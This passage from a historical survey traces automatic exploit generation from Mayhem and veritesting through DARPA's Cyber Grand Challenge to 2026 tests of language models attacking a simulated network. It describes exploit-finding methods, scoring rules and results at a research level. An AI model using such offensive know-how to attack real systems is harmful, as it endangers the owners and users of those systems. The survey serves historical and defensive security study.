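Mayhem produced working exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows. Twenty-five of the exploits used stack overflows and four used format strings. Generating an exploit took a median of 22 seconds, ranging from about two seconds for `iwconfig` to nearly four hours for a Windows program called Dizzy. Two of the flaws, in the Linux programs FreeRadius and Gnugol, were previously unknown. As with AEG's two discoveries, exploiting them required control of the program's environment variables.

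Twelve of the programs (just over 40%), including all seven on Windows, required symbolic reads. Without symbolic reads, Mayhem failed on these programs even after several hours.

Mayhem received much more help on some programs than on others. For 14 programs, the precondition specified only the length of the input, and for five it specified how the input began. For the other ten, the user supplied an input that crashed the program. Six of the seven Windows programs were in this group, so the Windows results are mainly evidence that Mayhem could turn a known crash into an exploit, as Heelan's tool had done in 2009.

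Mayhem could also be very sensitive to how much of a crashing input it was given. Cha and colleagues took six programs for which Mayhem needed such an input and gave it less and less of it. For most of the programs, there was a sharp threshold where removing a single character could keep Mayhem from finding the bug within the time limit. As with AEG, the group had chosen programs with known flaws and did not report how many others it had tried.

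Working without source code slowed Mayhem relatively little. It was on average 3.4 times slower than AEG on programs that both could exploit. For the six programs with published times, the slowdown ranged from about two times to nearly eight. Mayhem also compared well with KLEE on 25 Coreutils programs, covering an average of 97.56% of their code, though 21 of the programs were the smallest in the collection.

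Mayhem generated exploits only for stack overflows and format string vulnerabilities. It modelled about 30 Linux system calls and 12 Windows library functions, and could fail on programs that used others. It could follow only one thread, so it could not analyse programs whose threads exchange data. Taint analysis can also miss indirect effects of the input, which would make Mayhem skip relevant instructions.

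Mayhem also did not try to bypass address randomisation or non-executable memory, and Cha and colleagues acknowledged that these defences would probably stop its exploits. They suggested passing the exploits to Q, their earlier system for adapting exploits to these defences, but did not test the combination. Such restrictions were common at the time. According to the abstract of a 2014 Summercon talk, *The Automated Exploitation Grand Challenge*, most research assumed that defences were disabled or very limited.

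According to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, Mayhem also often failed to reach bugs deep inside large programs such as Internet Explorer, or bugs that appear only after a long exchange of messages, such as a login followed by several requests.

### Merging paths and testing Debian

The group's next study reduced path explosion and avoided hand-picked programs. Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, extended Mayhem with a technique that merges paths. They illustrated the problem with a loop like this one:

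```c
for (i = 0; i < 100; i++)
    if (input[i] == 'B')
        counter++;
if (counter == 75) bug();
```

The loop has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, one for each combination of "B" and other characters. About 2⁷⁸ of them lead to the bug, so a path chosen at random has roughly a one in four million chance of reaching it. KLEE, the original Mayhem and two other systems failed to find the bug within an hour.

At the `if` inside the loop, veritesting looks ahead to where the two branches meet again and describes both in one expression instead of forking. The new counter is the old counter plus one if the character is "B", and the old counter otherwise. After 100 passes there is still only one state, whose formula counts the "B"s in the input, and the solver has to find an input that makes that count 75. Veritesting found the bug in 47 seconds. When it reaches code it cannot summarise, such as a system call, it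 goes back to following separate paths.

Merging leaves fewer but harder formulas to solve. In a trial on 1,023 programs, the solver's share of the running time rose from 19% to 63%, and timeouts rose from 1.2% to 6.4%. Even so, the system found 148 bugs with merging and 76 without. However, merging missed 13 of the 76 bugs found without it, and it lowered code coverage in 206 programs while raising it in 446.

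The researchers then tested 33,248 programs from the Debian Linux distribution, using the same input settings for all of them and spending less than 15 minutes on each program per experiment. They found 11,687 distinct bugs in 4,379 programs. In 224 cases, the input overwrote the address of the next instruction, and the researchers confirmed working exploits for 152 of these. They estimated that the experiments would have cost 28 cents per bug at Amazon's prices for rented computers.

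So only 1.3% of the bugs yielded an exploit. Brumley (2018) gave later totals for Debian in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, and the proportion was similar, with 250 exploits from 13,875 bugs in 37,391 programs. Some of the remaining bugs may also have been exploitable, since the system recognised only a few kinds of exploit. The bug count may be somewhat inflated too. The researchers told bugs apart by the function calls leading up to each crash, so a flaw in a shared library could count several times.

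Most of the exploits would have been of little use to an attacker. In 2013 the group began reporting about 1,200 crashes to Debian's developers. Edge (2013), in *Mayhem finds 1200 bugs*, pointed out that people usually run such programs themselves, with their own access rights, so an attacker would first have to trick someone into running the program on a specially prepared input. Rebert (2013), in *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security*, agreed that most of the bugs had no security implications. He added that the tests had covered files, arguments, environment variables and standard input but not network connections, which remote attackers often use.

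The reports were still useful to Debian. Each came with an input that reproduced the crash, and the developers marked none of the first 1,043 as unreproducible. They had fixed 162 of the bugs by the time Avgerinos and colleagues published their study. This is better evidence of practical value than the 29 exploits from 2012, because the group had not selected the programs for their known flaws.

### ForAllSecure

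Edge regretted that the group had not released Mayhem's source code, even though DARPA had helped pay for the research, and guessed that the group planned to sell the tool. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Brumley, Thanassis Avgerinos and Alexandre Rebert had already founded a company, ForAllSecure, in 2012, the year of the Mayhem paper. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*, Brumley said that only a program's developer could normally check its security and that he wanted everyone to be able to do so.

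ForAllSecure entered DARPA's contest with a machine also called Mayhem. In *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, one of the company's engineers recalled that the team spent thousands of hours over two years extending the original system, and that much of the effort went into symbolic execution.

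## How DARPA turned the research into a contest, and what the contest showed

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge on 22 October 2013, the year after the Mayhem paper. In the announcement, DARPA (2013) offered the winner $2 million and wrote that entrants would have to "bridge the expert gap between security software and cutting-edge program analysis research". Mike Walker, the program manager, hoped to repeat the success of DARPA's earlier contests for self-driving vehicles.

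### The case for a contest between machines

In the contest rules of May 2014, DARPA (2014) wrote that automated techniques such as symbolic execution, constraint solving and fuzz testing could "assist the work of human software analysts". Each team was to improve these "semi-automated technologies" and combine them into an unmanned cyber reasoning system, DARPA's name for a machine in the contest. DARPA did not claim that existing tools could already do this, and it reserved the right to cancel the contest, giving "technical viability" as one possible reason.

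Walker had made the positive case in slides dated 14 November 2013. He started from capture the flag, a hacking contest in which every team receives the same flawed programs, defends its own copies and attacks everyone else's. He divided an expert player's work into steps, such as fuzzing, symbolic execution, deciding which results to pursue and building defences. He then listed "Seeds of Automation" beside the steps. These were existing papers and tools, including the fuzzers Radamsa and Defensics. On this view, many of the parts existed, but a person still had to choose between them and carry the results from one to the next.

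Walker's other argument came from computer chess. The first all-computer tournament took place in 1970, and by 1977 a program from Northwestern University had beaten a grandmaster. Walker attributed the advances of those seven years, such as better search methods and stored openings, to a contest that clearly showed which program was stronger. This is a reasonable argument for a machine-only contest but a weaker reason to expect quick success against people, since Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion until 1997.

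AFL's first public version appeared three weeks after DARPA's announcement, so it played no part in the agency's decision, but it mattered a great deal to the competitors.

### A simpler world for the machines

In June 2014 DARPA released DECREE, the contest's operating environment, which it built on Linux. By then 35 teams had registered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams* (2014), and ForAllSecure was one of seven that DARPA funded.

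DECREE made a program's environment much easier to model. KLEE had models for about 40 system calls and Mayhem for about 30. Modern Linux has over three hundred, according to Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues in *(State of) The Art of War*. DARPA proposed seven for DECREE, and the finished version also had seven. They let a program send, receive and wait for data, reserve and release memory, obtain random numbers, and stop. Because programs could not open files or start other programs, a team could model the whole environment accurately. DARPA also chose 32-bit x86 processors to make it easy to take part, and the Mayhem group had already modelled x86 instructions.

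The flaws were familiar too. DARPA promised "traditional memory corruption flaws" and published a list of 39 types as a starting point, but the list included heap overflows and the use of memory after its release, which neither AEG nor Mayhem could exploit. DARPA's programmers wrote new programs for the contest, each with its own way of communicating, so a machine could not rely on stored knowledge of existing software. The programs ranged from simple servers of 4 kilobytes to software of 10 megabytes.

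The repairs were hard to judge because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is secure. This follows from results by the mathematicians Alan Turing and Henry Rice, which Walker cited in his slides. His solution was "consensus evaluation", in which a repaired program counts as secure until a rival's input breaks it. This tests a repair only against the attacks that rivals find. In the final, DARPA made the test harder by giving every machine copies of its rivals' repaired programs to study.

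### Proof of vulnerability

A contest without human judges also needed a definition of success that software could check. DARPA used the proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates a flaw by an effect the referee can measure. In the qualifier, the input only had to crash the program in a way typical of memory corruption. In the final, DARPA accepted two stronger effects:

- The program jumps to an address agreed with the referee, while one of the processor's registers (its small internal storage cells) holds a second agreed number.
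- The machine obtains a value from a part of the program's memory that the referee has specified.

In the earlier `read_record` example, a proof of the first kind would be a name long enough to overwrite the return address with the agreed address, if the machine could also get the second number into a register. AEG's exploit predicate would then shrink to two equations, one for the instruction pointer and one for the register. The agreed address contained no code, and the program was supposed to crash when it got there. A machine therefore didn't need to inject code, locate it or get past non-executable memory, which AEG and Mayhem hadn't solved either.

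### Scoring

For each program in the qualifier, a machine could submit a repaired version and a proof. Its score was the product of three numbers:

```
score = availability × security × evaluation
```

Availability was 1 if the repaired program kept all its functions and stayed within certain limits, such as a 10% increase in running time. It fell towards 0 as the damage grew. Evaluation was 2 if the machine's proof worked on the original program and 1 if not. Security depended on R, the share of DARPA's own proofs that failed against the repaired program, and on C, which was 1 if every rival's proof failed too and 0 otherwise:

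```
security = 0                  if R = 0
security = 1 + (R + C) / 2    if R > 0
```

The table works through four cases in which the program keeps its full speed and function.

| Submission | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired program, working proof | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Perfect repair, no proof | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Repair that stops half of DARPA's proofs but not a rival's, working proof | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
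| Perfect repair, working proof | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A machine that could find flaws but not repair them would score nothing, and the qualifier's results reflect this. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues list how many programs each of the top nine teams crashed. ForAllSecure came first and crashed 77, but the second-place team crashed only 12 and the fourth-place team only nine. The ninth-place team crashed 65 and did not reach the final.

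### The missing research on repair

AEG and Mayhem stopped once they had an exploit, so exploit research offered little help with patching. Other researchers had built automatic repair tools. GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues presented in 2009, edits source code by trial and error until the program passes a set of tests, but the contestants had only binaries. ClearView, which Jeff Perkins, Martin Rinard and colleagues presented the same year, worked on binaries, learning conditions that held during normal runs and correcting the program when an attack violated one. But it relied on software that monitored the running program, and DARPA required each repaired program to work on its own.

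Brumley explained that ForAllSecure's machine, Mayhem, used two kinds of patch. The first added general protections, such as stack canaries, whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw. The second added a safety check where a particular bug occurred. Mayhem also generated its own test inputs for each program and replayed them on every candidate patch to check whether it broke any functions or slowed the program.

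Mayhem did not always use the patches. The limits were stricter in the final, where running time could rise by only 5% before the score fell. Under the formula DARPA had published for the final, an unpatched program still earned full marks for security in any round in which no rival attacked it successfully. Leaving a known flaw unpatched was therefore sometimes the better choice.

### What the qualifier showed about each method

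The 24-hour qualifier took place in June 2015. DARPA released the qualifier's 131 programs, which gave researchers a large common set for comparing published methods. A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose team Shellphish also competed, tested several methods on the 126 programs that consisted of a single binary.

One of these was the group's own hybrid. *Driller (2016)* describes a system that runs AFL until it stops finding new transitions. Driller then traces AFL's inputs with concolic execution, uses a solver to find changes that would reach new code, and passes the resulting inputs back to AFL, which resumes fuzzing. One contest program, which simulates electrical circuits, first requires a command number, either 13980 or 809110. AFL got stuck there almost immediately, after reaching 58 blocks of code. The solver found both numbers, and with further help at later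 checks, AFL crashed the program in about two and a quarter hours.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, from the same group, built most of the other methods into a single framework called angr, so that differences in the results would reflect the methods and not the quality of the programming. Each method could run for up to 24 hours on each program.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
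| Symbolic execution | 16 |
| Symbolic execution with merged paths (veritesting) | 11 |
| Either of the above | 23 |
| Fuzzing with AFL | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

Symbolic execution mostly found crashes on short paths because of path explosion. Merging paths let it reach some more bugs but overloaded the solver on others, as the Carnegie Mellon group had also found. *Driller* gives the same figure of 16 for a run that did merge paths, so the exact number for symbolic execution is uncertain, but the gap between it and fuzzing is far too large for this to change the comparison. However, the symbolic engine was a reimplementation of Mayhem's published design, and ForAllSecure had improved the original considerably by then.

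Driller had a modest advantage over AFL. AFL's fuzzing, which takes little computation, was enough to crash most of the programs. It failed to crash 58 and got stuck on 41 of them. Concolic execution produced useful new inputs for 13 of those 41, and nine then crashed.

Two other methods that report suspicious code without producing an input did badly. One estimates the possible values of each variable without running the program, and it found 27 real flaws and raised 130 false alarms. The other runs each function symbolically in isolation, and it found 25 and raised 346.

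Exploit generation had the worst results. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used methods modelled on AEG, Mayhem and Heelan's 2009 tool, and produced exploits for only four of the 126 programs. This was partly because the qualifier required only crashes, so many of the flaws could not lead to a hijack. But the methods also failed on some flaws that could. In one program, a function decodes the input through a `switch` statement and writes a fixed byte for each case. The bytes that overflow the buffer depend on the input, but on any single path they are constants. The solver cannot change the return address without leaving the path that caused the crash, and finding another path among so many is the path explosion problem again.

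### The final and the match against people

Seven machines competed in the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. DARPA declared Mayhem the winner, ahead of TECHx's Xandra and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish. Walker called the event "clear proof of principle" that automated defence at machine speed was possible.

Mayhem won with a combination of methods. Brumley reported that fuzzing found 67% of its bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but these shares reflect only which method finally found each bug. Symbolic execution often reached a promising part of a program first, and fuzzing then found the bug there. Brumley said his group had once looked for the single best technique but concluded from the contest that this was a mistake.

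The machines proved flaws in 20 of the final's 82 sets of programs, according to figures that Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, posted in April 2017 on Dailydave, the mailing list where Aitel had criticised AEG. In at least five of those 20, they found flaws that the programmers had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, which had also dominated the results of AEG and Mayhem. Eagle counted only one legitimate proof based on heap corruption, although he noted that every program managed its heap in a way that was new to the machines. The contest extended automation from finding exploits to the whole cycle of attack and repair, but it did little to widen the range of flaws that machines could exploit.

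Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest and came last. It scored 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. Brumley, who also mentored the winning team, wrote that Mayhem was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. Mayhem also exploited a line of code that human players had suspected but could not exploit.

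The outcome matched DARPA's expectations. In *Machine vs. Machine*, Walker (2015) had warned that the first generation of systems would not be able to "meaningfully compete against expert analysts" or defend real networks. The rules had included reasoning abilities beyond those of human experts, but as a long-term aim. The final supports Walker's narrower claim that the whole process could run without people, at least on small programs in an environment designed for it.

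### The methods since 2016

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. It used real open-source software, gave the machines the source code and let them use large language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the machines found 54 of 63 planted flaws, repaired 43 and discovered 18 real ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which examined the code of the seven finalists, found that all of them ran several fuzzers in parallel and six used language models to write the fuzzers' starting inputs. Only the winner, Team Atlanta, used concolic execution, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of its lead to a system that kept running while others broke down. A crash again counted as proof of a flaw, so the contest did not test exploit generation. Research on the two older methods,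 fuzzing and concolic execution, continues. *Code-Augur* (2026) cites *Agentic Fuzzing* and *Agentic concolic execution*, both from 2026.

Language models can now carry out complete attacks. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Unlike DARPA's 2016 programs, the network had no deliberately planted way in. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The security company Irregular separately tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones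 and none in the top category.
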